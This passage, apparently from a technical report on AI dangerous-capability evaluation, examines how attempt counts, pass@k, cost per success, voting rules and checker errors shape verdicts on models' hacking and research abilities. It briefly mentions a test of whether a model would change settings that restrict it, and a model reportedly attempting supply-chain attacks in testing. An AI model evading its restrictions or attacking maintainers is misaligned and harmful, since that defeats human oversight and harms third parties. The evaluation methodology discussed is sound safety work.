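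Anthropic's practice in 2025 did not fully follow its own reasoning either. Its report describes different threats for different kinds of hacking exercise. It notes that real servers resist repeated intrusion attempts, and that success after many tries at a network attack may not help a novice who needs the model to work alone. Yet Anthropic scored nearly all of these exercises at pass@30. That is defensible for ruling out a capability, because pass@k never falls as k rises, so a model that does badly with 30 attempts would do no better with one. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a successful model is. The overall result, 13 of 23 easy exercises and 4 of 13 medium ones, also combines pass@30 scores with pass@5 scores from large network simulations, so it doesn't describe any particular attacker.

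OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench by the time it published its GPT-6 Astra report in September 2026, because models had become too good at it. It reported both pass@1 and pass@4 for a new test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. This work is done offline, so four attempts is, if anything, a low number. For pass@4, OpenAI counted the text the model produced in all four attempts, so readers can see how much the retries added.

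### Expected cost per success

Cost matters to both sides of this argument, but a pass@k score does not measure it. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $2, one success costs $200 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so a model with a 1% success rate may still be dangerous.

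An attacker who spends exactly $200 may still fail, because the chance of at least one success in those 100 attempts (the task's pass@100) is 63%. The table shows the approximate budgets needed for a 50% and a 95% chance of success, both in this example and for two results that Irregular published for a leading model it does not name.

| Task | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success | Budget for a 50% chance | Budget for a 95% chance |
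|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | $2 | $200 | $138 | $598 |
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $156 | $667 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | $683 | $2,853 |

The network task has the higher success rate but costs about four times as much per success, partly because Irregular allowed each attempt ten times as many steps. A reader who saw only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the network task is easier for an attacker on a limited budget.

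Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a low success rate still translates into a manageable cost. This makes sense for the attackers it has in mind, who have limited money, go after many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular agrees that it makes less sense for a government agency attacking one sensitive system. A failed attempt in that case can alert the defenders or cause a political crisis, so a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than the price.

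The estimate is imprecise when successes are rare. Irregular does not say how many attempts lie behind its figures, but one success in 60 would give the 1.7% in the table. A 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.04% to 9%, which puts the expected cost between $43 and $9,000. Attackers' costs also differ from evaluators', since a skilled group may have a more efficient harness and an unskilled one may be unable to reproduce the evaluators' setup.

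If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success cannot be calculated. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they stopped, including spending on tools and human help, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Outsiders can judge effort better from that figure than from the attempt count alone, since ten attempts could take ten minutes of computing or ten days.

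Cost can also fall in ways that pass@k doesn't measure. In Irregular's tests of real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token. A pass@k score reflects only the higher success rate, but an attacker also benefits from the lower cost.

### Fixing k before the test

Evaluators should settle k, the threshold and the reason for each before they run the test, because choosing k after seeing the results often lets them decide whether the model reaches the threshold. A threshold can't be interpreted without its k. If every task in a suite were equally hard, a 50% threshold would correspond to a success rate per attempt of 6.7% at pass@10 and 50% at pass@1.

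For a suite of hacking exercises, evaluators might first state that they are worried about a criminal group with $1,000 to spend and its own copy of the target to practise on. If an attempt costs $20, the group can afford 50 attempts, so k is 50. The evaluators then pick a threshold, perhaps an average pass@50 of 20%, and explain why that much success would be dangerous. Estimating pass@50 takes at least 50 attempts per exercise. If they can't run that many, they should say so and report what they could run, without presenting a pass@10 score as equivalent to pass@50.

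They may also worry about an intruder who gets one chance at a monitored network. The same runs give a pass@1 score for that threat, but that score needs its own threshold, also set in advance.

Evaluators need to write down why they chose k because the number goes out of date. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. If the price of an attempt in the hacking suite also fell tenfold, from $20 to $2, the same group could afford 500 attempts instead of 50. Evaluators who kept k at 50 would then be testing for an attacker with only $100 to spend.

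## How the number of attempts changes a danger verdict

In spring 2025, Google DeepMind recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of AI research ability, and the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.73. The model had not changed, and the company still judged it to be below the dangerous level. By contrast, the number of attempts mattered a great deal in a hacking exercise run by the UK government. If the first models able to complete the exercise had been given only one attempt, they would more likely than not have looked incapable of it.

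### Google's recalculated score

The research test was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Each takes a human expert several hours. In one, the model has to make a training script run faster without changing the result. Google left out two problems that need internet access. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the poor solution it started from, and 1 means it matched a good human solution.

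Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) included no dangerous-capability results when Google first published it on 16 April 2025. According to a critic of company testing, Google then reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15, based on one attempt per problem. The 9 May version of the card lists 0.73 instead and notes that Google recalculated the result using METR's method.

METR's method sets a total time budget for each problem, divides it into separate runs and counts the best one. Google later described using this method on an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 32 hours, which allows 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For the shorter runs, Google made 64 attempts, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 and took the best score in each sample. This is close to a pass@43 score estimated from 64 attempts, adapted to a test with scores between 0 and 1. On one problem,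 the model doesn't have access to its score, so Google averaged the runs instead, because the model would have had no way to identify the best run.

A change this large is possible if a model does badly on most runs and well on a few. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on one run in ten and 0.08 on the rest. Its average is about 0.15, but the best of 16 runs averages 0.67 and the best of 43 averages 0.79. All three figures are accurate, but the higher two are closer to what a company that wanted to automate research would get, because it could afford to run the model many times and keep the best result. It would pay correspondingly more for each result.

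Google used the result to judge whether the model had reached either of two danger levels. The first was the ability to fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, and Google concluded that the model had not reached it. The second was the ability to make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Google had no dedicated test for this, but it answered "likely no" because a model that did so poorly on RE-Bench compared with experts probably couldn't speed up research much.

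The May card changed the score but kept this reasoning. It still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance and relied on its "poor median performance". A model can have a poor median and still score 0.73 on the best of many attempts. But if occasional good runs are what matter for speeding up research, the median was the wrong measure, and Google did not explain why it should still decide the verdict.

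By August the argument had changed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. With at least 20 attempts per problem and the same 32-hour budget, this version scored 0.96. Google judged this to be below its alert threshold, the score at which it starts preparing for a dangerous level. Earlier that summer, it had explained that the threshold was above human performance because RE-Bench problems are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. That is reasonable, but Google did not publish the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close 0.96 came to it. They also can't tell whether the verdict stayed the same after a nearly fivefold increase in the score because the threshold was very high or because the score had little to do with the decision.

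### Ten attempts at a corporate network

The Last Ones is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders or security monitoring, so a clumsy attempt has no consequences.

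Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Accounts of GPT-5.5's result differ because AISI has published two figures. The Decoder reported AISI's first results, in which GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives GPT-5.5 three in ten and does not explain the difference. It also gives six in ten for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed the attack in seven of ten attempts.

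The last two columns of the table show what the institute could have found if it had run only one or three of the ten attempts, picked at random.

| Model | Completed, of ten | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance that one attempt fails | Chance that three all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 | 3–56% | 80% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 | 7–65% | 70% | 29% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 7–65% | 70% | 29% |
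| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 26–88% | 40% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 35–93% | 30% | 1% |

The dispute over two or three completions hardly matters, since the intervals for the two figures overlap almost entirely. The number of attempts matters much more, because if the institute had run one attempt per model instead of ten, it would probably have reported that neither GPT-5.5 nor the first Mythos Preview checkpoint could carry out the attack.

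The institute's second exercise, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had solved it when the institute first reported on GPT-5.5. The institute then found that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved it in three of ten attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also got ten attempts, luck alone could fairly easily explain the change. When two equally capable models make ten attempts each and succeed three times in total, all three successes come from the second model about one time in ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck too. But the newer checkpoint did better on both exercises, and the institute reports stronger cyber results from it overall, so it probably is more capable.

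### One attempt or four

On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

The extra attempts raised both scores by similar amounts, 11 points for Astra and 13 for Sol, so the gap between the models stayed above 30 points. But they cut Astra's failures from 12.0% of tasks to 0.8%, while Sol still failed on 31.3%, down from 44.1%. An attacker who failed once with Astra could reasonably expect a few retries to solve the problem, but often could not expect that with Sol.

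The extra attempts change a verdict only if the threshold lies between a model's scores on one attempt and on four. A threshold of 60% would clear Sol on one attempt and flag it on four. A threshold of 90% would do the same to Astra. A threshold of 80% would clear Sol and flag Astra either way, so a critic who complained that OpenAI had used too few attempts would be right about the method, but four attempts would have given the same verdicts. Readers can check this when a report gives the threshold and the scores at two values of k.

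OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. This verdict did not depend on a few points on SRE-Bench. Experts testing the model without its usual safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run their own code in well-protected browsers.

Unequal attempt counts can also distort comparisons between models. Google gave Deep Think 50 attempts at each of the hardest challenges in one of its hacking tests and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 Pro versions also had 50 attempts, but older models had between 10 and 30. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 26% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 50. Some of the apparent progress since those older models may come from the additional attempts. Google printed the counts under the chart,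 so a careful reader can allow for this.

### How often a short test misses an ability

The chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls slowly as n grows when the success rate p is low. At a true success rate of 30%, the chance of missing the ability is 70% with one attempt, 34% with three and 3% with ten. The table gives the chance of a miss at other success rates and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

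| True success rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 74% | 40% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 299 |

Ten attempts are enough to detect an ability like the one Mythos Preview first showed on The Last Ones, but they will usually miss an ability that appears in one attempt in thirty. An attacker with a cheap model and a private copy of the target could still exploit that rarer ability.

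These figures are for a single task. A large suite is much less likely to miss a general ability, even with one attempt per task. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 40 hacking exercises, it will solve four on average with one attempt at each, and the chance that it solves none is only 1.5%. The evaluators would still learn little about any particular exercise, but they wouldn't conclude that the model can't hack.

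Attempt counts therefore matter most when the verdict depends on a few long exercises, which are also the most expensive to repeat. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK institute, gave each model five attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five 17% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would fail all five 59% of the time. The study avoids much of this problem by measuring how many of the 32 steps the model completed, which is informative even when no attempt reaches the end.

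### What zero successes can rule out

When every attempt fails, the usual standard error is no help. A better approach is to ask which success rates would make so many failures surprising. The usual convention treats a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that the failures leave open, u, is then the one at which n failures in a row have exactly a 5% chance:

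(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every attempt fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 95% after one attempt, 63% after three, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. For more than about 20 attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation. The bound is not an estimate of the model's ability, because after ten failures the true rate may well be zero, even though the test hasn't ruled out 25%.

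Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could notice facts about its own situation and act on them, for instance by changing the settings that restrict it. The model failed all 50 trials on 8 of the 11 challenges. For each of those eight, the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8% per attempt. A model at that bound would still have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The result is worse if the attacker can make as many attempts as the evaluators did. By definition, a model at the bound fails n times in a row only 5% of the time, so an attacker with n attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Evaluators who see only failures in n attempts can therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only that such an attacker has a more than 95% chance of success.

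To rule out more than a 10% chance of success in k attempts, the evaluator needs an upper bound low enough that k attempts all fail at least 90% of the time. Substituting the formula for u gives

0.05^(k/n) ≥ 0.9, so n ≥ k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4k.

The evaluator therefore needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker on that one task, and all of them must fail. This means 29 runs for an attacker with one attempt and 285 for an attacker with ten. The multiple depends heavily on how much risk is acceptable. Ruling out more than a 50% chance that the attacker succeeds takes about 4.3 times as many attempts as the attacker has, while ruling out more than a 1% chance takes about 298 times as many.

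If the evaluator and attacker pay the same price per attempt, the evaluator also has to spend about 28 times the attacker's budget. To rule out a more than 10% chance that the criminal group succeeds with $1,000 and 50 attempts, the evaluator needs 1,422 failed attempts, which cost about $28,000 per exercise and more than $1.1 million for 40 exercises. On The Last Ones, 285 attempts at 100 million tokens each would use up to 28.5 billion tokens.

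Evaluators could try to avoid this by making a claim about the whole suite. The average success rate over a suite is the right measure of general hacking ability, but a low average doesn't show that every dangerous task is out of reach. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of 40 exercises. Those 400 failures put an upper bound of 0.75% on its average success rate. But a model with a 26% success rate on one exercise and zero on the other 39 averages only 0.65%, and would produce the same 400 failures about 5% of the time. Someone who needed only that one kind of attack would have a 95% chance of success in ten attempts.

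These bounds apply only under the conditions of the test. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on recent flaws in the Chrome browser with a limit of 300 turns per attempt, and it scored 5.5%. When the model ran into fewer limits, it scored 11.5%. More attempts under the original limit would have made the 5.5% figure more precise.

### Evidence that can replace attempts

Very few evaluators run 285 attempts at a task, and they don't always need to. The calculation assumes that evaluators know nothing else about the model, when they usually know a lot. For example, if a model can't list the files on a machine, they can conclude without hundreds of attempts that it can't take over a corporate network.

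The stronger the other evidence that a model lacks an ability, the fewer failed attempts evaluators need. Suppose a model either solves an exercise 10% of the time or can't solve it at all, and both seem equally likely before the test. It takes 28 straight failures to bring the probability that the model can solve it below 5%. If easier tests had already reduced that probability to 20%, 15 failures would be enough. This saves almost half the attempts, but the evaluators now have to defend the 20%, which is usually a judgement that outsiders can't check.

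Results on easier tasks are the most common source of such evidence. Google used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry this way, reasoning that a model needs such knowledge to help cause severe harm, although knowledge alone is not enough. The inference works when the model fails the easier questions but is much weaker once it passes them. On Google's older hacking tests, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. The easy and medium results no longer give any reason to expect failure on the hard challenges. The model had ten attempts at each hard challenge, and ten failures alone leave open a success rate of up to 26% on that challenge. The saving is therefore smallest for the most capable models, where a mistaken verdict matters most.

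Partial progress distinguishes failures that look the same in a pass@k score. One model may fail all ten attempts at The Last Ones without getting past the third step, while another reaches the thirtieth every time. In the institute's first results, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 of the 32 steps. If those averages cover the same ten attempts, the unsuccessful ones got through roughly 18 to 20 steps. Ten failures that got that far should worry a reader more than a 0% score alone would.

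Testing a single step can also support a rule-out claim with fewer tokens. An attack can't succeed more often than any step it depends on, so an upper bound on the success rate of one essential step also applies to the whole attack. If that step takes a tenth of the tokens, 285 attempts at it use about as many tokens as 28 attempts at the full exercise. The evaluators have to start the model at that point in the attack, with everything it would have gained by then, and show that there is no way around the step. Showing this is difficult because a capable hacker looks for ways around such steps.

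Cooling Tower shows how partial progress can mislead. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office network before they reached the industrial controls, so their failures gave almost no information about whether they could attack the controls. The newer checkpoint completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, although a reader might have expected the specialised part at the end to be a further obstacle.

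Developers also rely on results from earlier versions of a model. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated only some of the hacking tests. It made no test attempts with the new version in biology, AI research or deception, arguing that the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds and the new one was therefore unlikely to have reached a dangerous level. This can be reasonable when the earlier model was far below the threshold and the update is small. But AISI draws the opposite lesson from Mythos Preview, because a newer checkpoint changed its estimate of what the best models could do even though no new model had been released. A developer who relies on an older version's results should therefore at least rerun, on the new version, the tests where the older one came closest to the threshold.

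Other kinds of testing can also make a verdict more worrying. For Deep Think, Google asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through scenarios in which someone with few resources tries to build a biological or similar weapon. On its existing written questions, Google still found that the model did not consistently get people through the hardest stages. But the experts judged that it would help substantially more than web searches with some parts of the work. Mainly because of that judgement and the model's general capabilities, Google decided Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and added safeguards before releasing it.

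## Best-of-n, majority vote and other ways to combine attempts

The rule evaluators use to combine attempts into a score can change the result as much as the number of attempts does. Which rule suits a user depends on what that user can do with the model's outputs.

| Rule | What the score measures | User it models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (pass@1 on pass-or-fail tasks) | The average result of one attempt | Someone who acts on the first output, or tries many targets once each |
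| Pass@k | Whether any of k attempts succeeds | Someone who can test every output and recognise one that works |
| Best-of-n with an imperfect scorer | Whether the attempt that the scorer picks succeeds | Someone who can rank the outputs but can act on only one |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common answer is right | Someone who can't judge the answers but can ask again and compare |
| Maximum progress | How far the best single attempt gets | Someone who keeps the best run and discards the rest |
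| Pooled progress | Every stage that at least one attempt completes | Someone who can join pieces from different runs |

### One question, 32 attempts

Suppose evaluators ask a model why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The model gives the right cause in 30% of attempts, the same wrong cause in 50%, and various other wrong causes, each rare, in the remaining 20%. If the evaluators run 32 attempts, the mean score is about 30%, and the chance that at least one answer is right (pass@32) is 1 − 0.7³², or more than 99.99%. But the right answer wins a majority vote only about 10% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, because the popular wrong answer usually gets more votes.

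The 10% figure applies to a novice who can't check any answers and would usually end up with the wrong cause. A novice who could test the two most common answers with a quick experiment would nearly always find the right cause, because it is almost certain to be one of them. A low majority-vote score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't help someone with even a modest ability to check its answers.

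As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes gets closer to the model's underlying probability of giving it, so the majority vote ends up choosing the most probable answer, right or wrong. Pass@k keeps rising because each extra attempt is another chance to get the right answer once. The table adds an easier question, for which the model gives the right answer 80% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 20%.

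| Attempts | Harder question, pass@k | Harder question, majority vote | Easier question, majority vote | Average majority-vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| 8 | 94% | 26% | 97% | 61% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 10% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% | over 99.9% | 51% |

The average first rises, because eight attempts are enough for the vote to get the easier question right reliably, and then falls towards 50% as the popular wrong answer to the harder question wins the vote more often. On a large suite, the majority-vote score levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

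*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reviews the known limits of majority voting. Voting hurts performance on hard tasks, and when tasks vary in difficulty, the score can rise and fall as attempts increase. Voting is also hard to apply when answers aren't discrete. For example, two working exploits will rarely consist of the same code, so evaluators would usually have no matching answers to count.

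### Multiple choice

Pass@k rewards guessing on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random reaches 94% at pass@10 on four-option questions, and still reaches 65% with ten options. A majority vote leaves it at 25% on four-option questions however many attempts it gets, because each option is equally likely to win.

Pass@10 can also rank models backwards. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to the same question and is right on 70% of a set of four-option questions, while another guesses at random. The first model's pass@10 is 70%, and the guesser's is about 94%. A majority vote ranks them correctly, at 70% and about 25%. Some developers use majority votes on biology tests.

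Voting can also bring out knowledge that a single attempt misses. If the model in the laboratory example gave the right cause 50% of the time and the popular wrong one 30%, a vote over 32 attempts would be right about 90% of the time. Evaluators who reported only the mean of 50% would understate what a novice willing to ask repeatedly could get from the model.

The choice of rule is therefore open to abuse. A developer who wants a model to look safe can take a majority vote on questions whose answers a user could easily check, and a critic who wants it to look dangerous can report pass@10 on multiple-choice questions.

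### Picking one output without an answer key

Many tasks fall between these cases, because the user can't test every output but has some way of scoring which ones are better. The best-of-n score is then pass@n multiplied by how often the scorer picks a success when there is one, so it can't exceed pass@n.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues measured how far a realistic scorer fell below that ceiling, using a version of Codex they had trained further on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick the best of 100 attempts. When they instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which is roughly the most likely program under the model, it solved 44.5%.

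Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability under the model gave a working one in 57% of the cases where one existed, and achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over a single attempt. When Chen and colleagues summed the log-probabilities instead, which favours short programs, the result could be slightly worse than picking at random.

These numbers are old, and current models are probably much better at judging their own work. But choosing the best attempt is still a problem wherever no automatic test exists. If biologists read ten protocols from a model and grade the best one, the score applies to a user who can judge protocols as well as a biologist. A novice with the same ten protocols might choose a worse one, in which case pass@10 would overstate how much the model helped them.

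### When the checker passes failures

Automatic tests also pass some incorrect programs. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the ordinary unit tests for two sets of coding problems and ran them against much larger hidden sets of tests, and some failed. One model-written program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this because their lists contained only whole numbers.

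Weaker models produced these false passes at higher rates. To see why this limits what repeated attempts can do, suppose a user keeps trying until an output passes a check. If each attempt truly succeeds with probability p, and the check passes a failed attempt with probability f, the output they end up with works with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

When p and f are both 1%, a passing attempt has about a 50% chance of working. If p is 10% and f stays at 1%, the chance is 92%. Extra attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt works. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by a stronger model.

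They also worked out how many attempts a user should make when acting on a false pass does harm. When that harm was set at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. Models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where false passes are more common. The experiment covered short programs and models that are now old, and for some models the best number of attempts was much higher when false passes did little harm. A false pass wastes a few minutes for an attacker testing exploits on a private copy, but it does far more harm to someone who has one chance at a monitored network.

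False passes inflate the score, and the inflation grows with k. If a checker wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, it credits 1% of unsolved tasks at k = 1, about 10% at k = 10 and 63% at k = 100. If a model can't solve any of 40 tasks, its pass@100 score would still count about 25 of them as solved. To keep this false credit below 5% at k = 100, the checker must wrongly pass no more than about one failed attempt in 2,000.

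This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every task. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the problem. When errors are concentrated this way, fewer tasks are wrongly counted as solved. If four of the 40 exercises have a checker that passes 10% of failures and the other 36 have perfect checkers, the overall error rate is still 1%, but pass@100 wrongly counts only those four exercises, 10% of the suite, as solved.

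Evaluators can catch false passes with fairly little work by checking the successes by hand. A hundred attempts at each of 40 impossible exercises would produce about 40 false passes, and a person can read 40 transcripts much more easily than 4,000. Developers have a good reason to check, because each false pass they find makes the model look safer.

Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with the real failures. A high k partly compensates for them. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and the checker misses half of its successes, pass@1 falls from 30% to 15%, but pass@32 stays above 99%. A high k helps less when successes are rare. On a task that the model solves 1% of the time, the same checker would cut pass@100 from 63% to 39%.

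Designers of hacking tests have to trade these two errors against each other. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For the stages that involve building an exploit, its checker runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. In one set of runs, 429 submissions hard-coded a memory address that the model had leaked or guessed, and none earned credit. The same rule denies credit to exploits that work only some of the time. Lee and Brumley accept this because they want to measure reliable exploits, though an attacker who can retry might be satisfied with an unreliable one.

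Whether a pass is false can depend on the claim it is used to support. In ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, the model must use a specified flaw to steal a secret flag. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157. The other 69 don't show that it could exploit the flaw it was given, but they are still break-ins, so they count for a reader who is worried about attacks.

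A language model judges whether each exploit used the intended flaw. In the tests that Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the judge was always the model that had written the exploit, so each model in the comparison had a different judge. A model that judged more strictly would score lower, even if its exploits were just as good.

### The best run or all runs together

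When a test awards partial credit, evaluators can report the average score, the best score, or a pooled score that counts everything any attempt achieved. Suppose a hacking task has 16 stages. One attempt completes 8 of them, and another completes 6, including 3 that the first missed. The average score is 7 stages (44%), the best is 8 (50%) and the pooled score is 11 (69%).

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much simulated money models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They gave each model eight attempts at each of 12 contracts and reported its best results. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Reporting the maximum is reasonable here because a thief could rehearse the attack in a private simulation, see how much each version would take and use only the best one.

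Pooling is harder to justify. An attacker can copy working code from one run into another, but the pieces may not work together. Two runs might trigger the same flaw in incompatible ways, so that one run's method of reading memory is useless with the other's method of writing to it. The pooled score still shows which stages the model can complete, but not that any attempt came close to a complete attack.

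### ExploitBench under two rules

ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 stages, called flags. They run from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and escaping V8's internal sandbox, to running the attacker's own code. Lee and Brumley made three attempts per flaw and pooled the flags. They had five attempts per flaw for Anthropic's models, but used only three in the main results so that every company's models had the same number.

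The companies have since used different rules. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI pools the flags from five attempts at each flaw, divides by 16 and averages over the 41 flaws. It calls the result "Cap Percent". Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports a similarly named "Cap%". Anthropic also ran five attempts per flaw, but it calculates Cap% from three chosen at random. Its definition doesn't explicitly mention pooling, though the benchmark's own rule and the use of three attempts suggest it.

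A model gets a higher expected score from five pooled attempts than from three unless it captures each flag either every time or never.

| Chance of capturing a flag in one attempt | Pooled over three | Pooled over five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 14 points |
| 23% | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 9 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 1 point |

The two extra attempts can add at most 19 points on average, and the real gain is probably smaller, because strong models capture many flags nearly every time. But it can still exceed the gaps between leading models. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed 78.5% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the 70% came from three attempts and the 78.5% from five, Opus 5's expected score with five attempts could be anywhere from 70% to about 87%, and readers couldn't tell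 which model was ahead.

Readers draw conclusions from smaller gaps. Penligent, a security vendor, compared published ExploitBench scores of 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, and concluded that Mythos 5 had a measurable advantage. OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview. If Sol's score pools five attempts and the Anthropic models' scores pool three, both Anthropic models probably lead Sol by more than the published gaps.

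The companies could fix this without running anything new. There are ten ways to choose three attempts from five, and averaging the pooled score over all ten gives a three-attempt score that is less noisy than one random choice. This is the standard pass@k estimator with n = 5 and k = 3, applied to each flag. If a developer published how many of its five attempts captured each flag, readers could calculate the score for any k up to five. Other differences would remain, such as the harness and the level of reasoning effort, and Anthropic warns that its scores may not be comparable with those on public leaderboards.

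The mean avoids the problem because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of the 16 flags per attempt, or 74%. When the harness prompted it to continue after stopping early, the average rose to 12.61, or 79%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the mean share of flags. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of the same kind of hacking, reports the share of runs that reach either of the benchmark's top two tiers out of five, which cover escaping the sandbox and taking control of the program. Both measures describe a typical run and don't show what an attacker would gain by retrying.

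Comparing the share of flaws exploited at least once with the share of runs that succeeded can hide real progress. In Lee and Brumley's results, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws with the plain harness and on 16 with a harness that prompted it to keep going. Cheng and colleagues combined the two sets, which gave six attempts per flaw, and reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. The improvement looks small because the first percentage is a share of flaws and the second is a share of runs. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited with the plain harness, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three, so only about 30% of all its plain-harness runs succeeded.

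Pooling attempts also lets models reach a benchmark's maximum score sooner. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that this score combines five attempts per flaw. A model that captured all 16 flags in only 60% of its attempts at each flaw would still have about a two-in-three chance of a pooled score of 100%.

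OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws from June to August 2026, partly because the model might have learned about older ones in training. It scored 39.0%, but this test measured how often the model ran its own code and gave no credit for earlier stages. The drop from 100% therefore reflects both newer flaws and a stricter scoring rule, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

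## Reading the shape of a published curve

A pass@k curve shows how much each extra attempt added, which a single score can't show. But the curve's shape also depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, so readers have to account for that before using the curve to judge how hard the evaluators tried.

### Why the climb is slow

Suppose a suite has ten hacking exercises. The model solves each of three exercises in 50% of attempts, each of another three in 5%, and each of the remaining four in 0.2%. The table shows the average chance that it has solved an exercise at least once.

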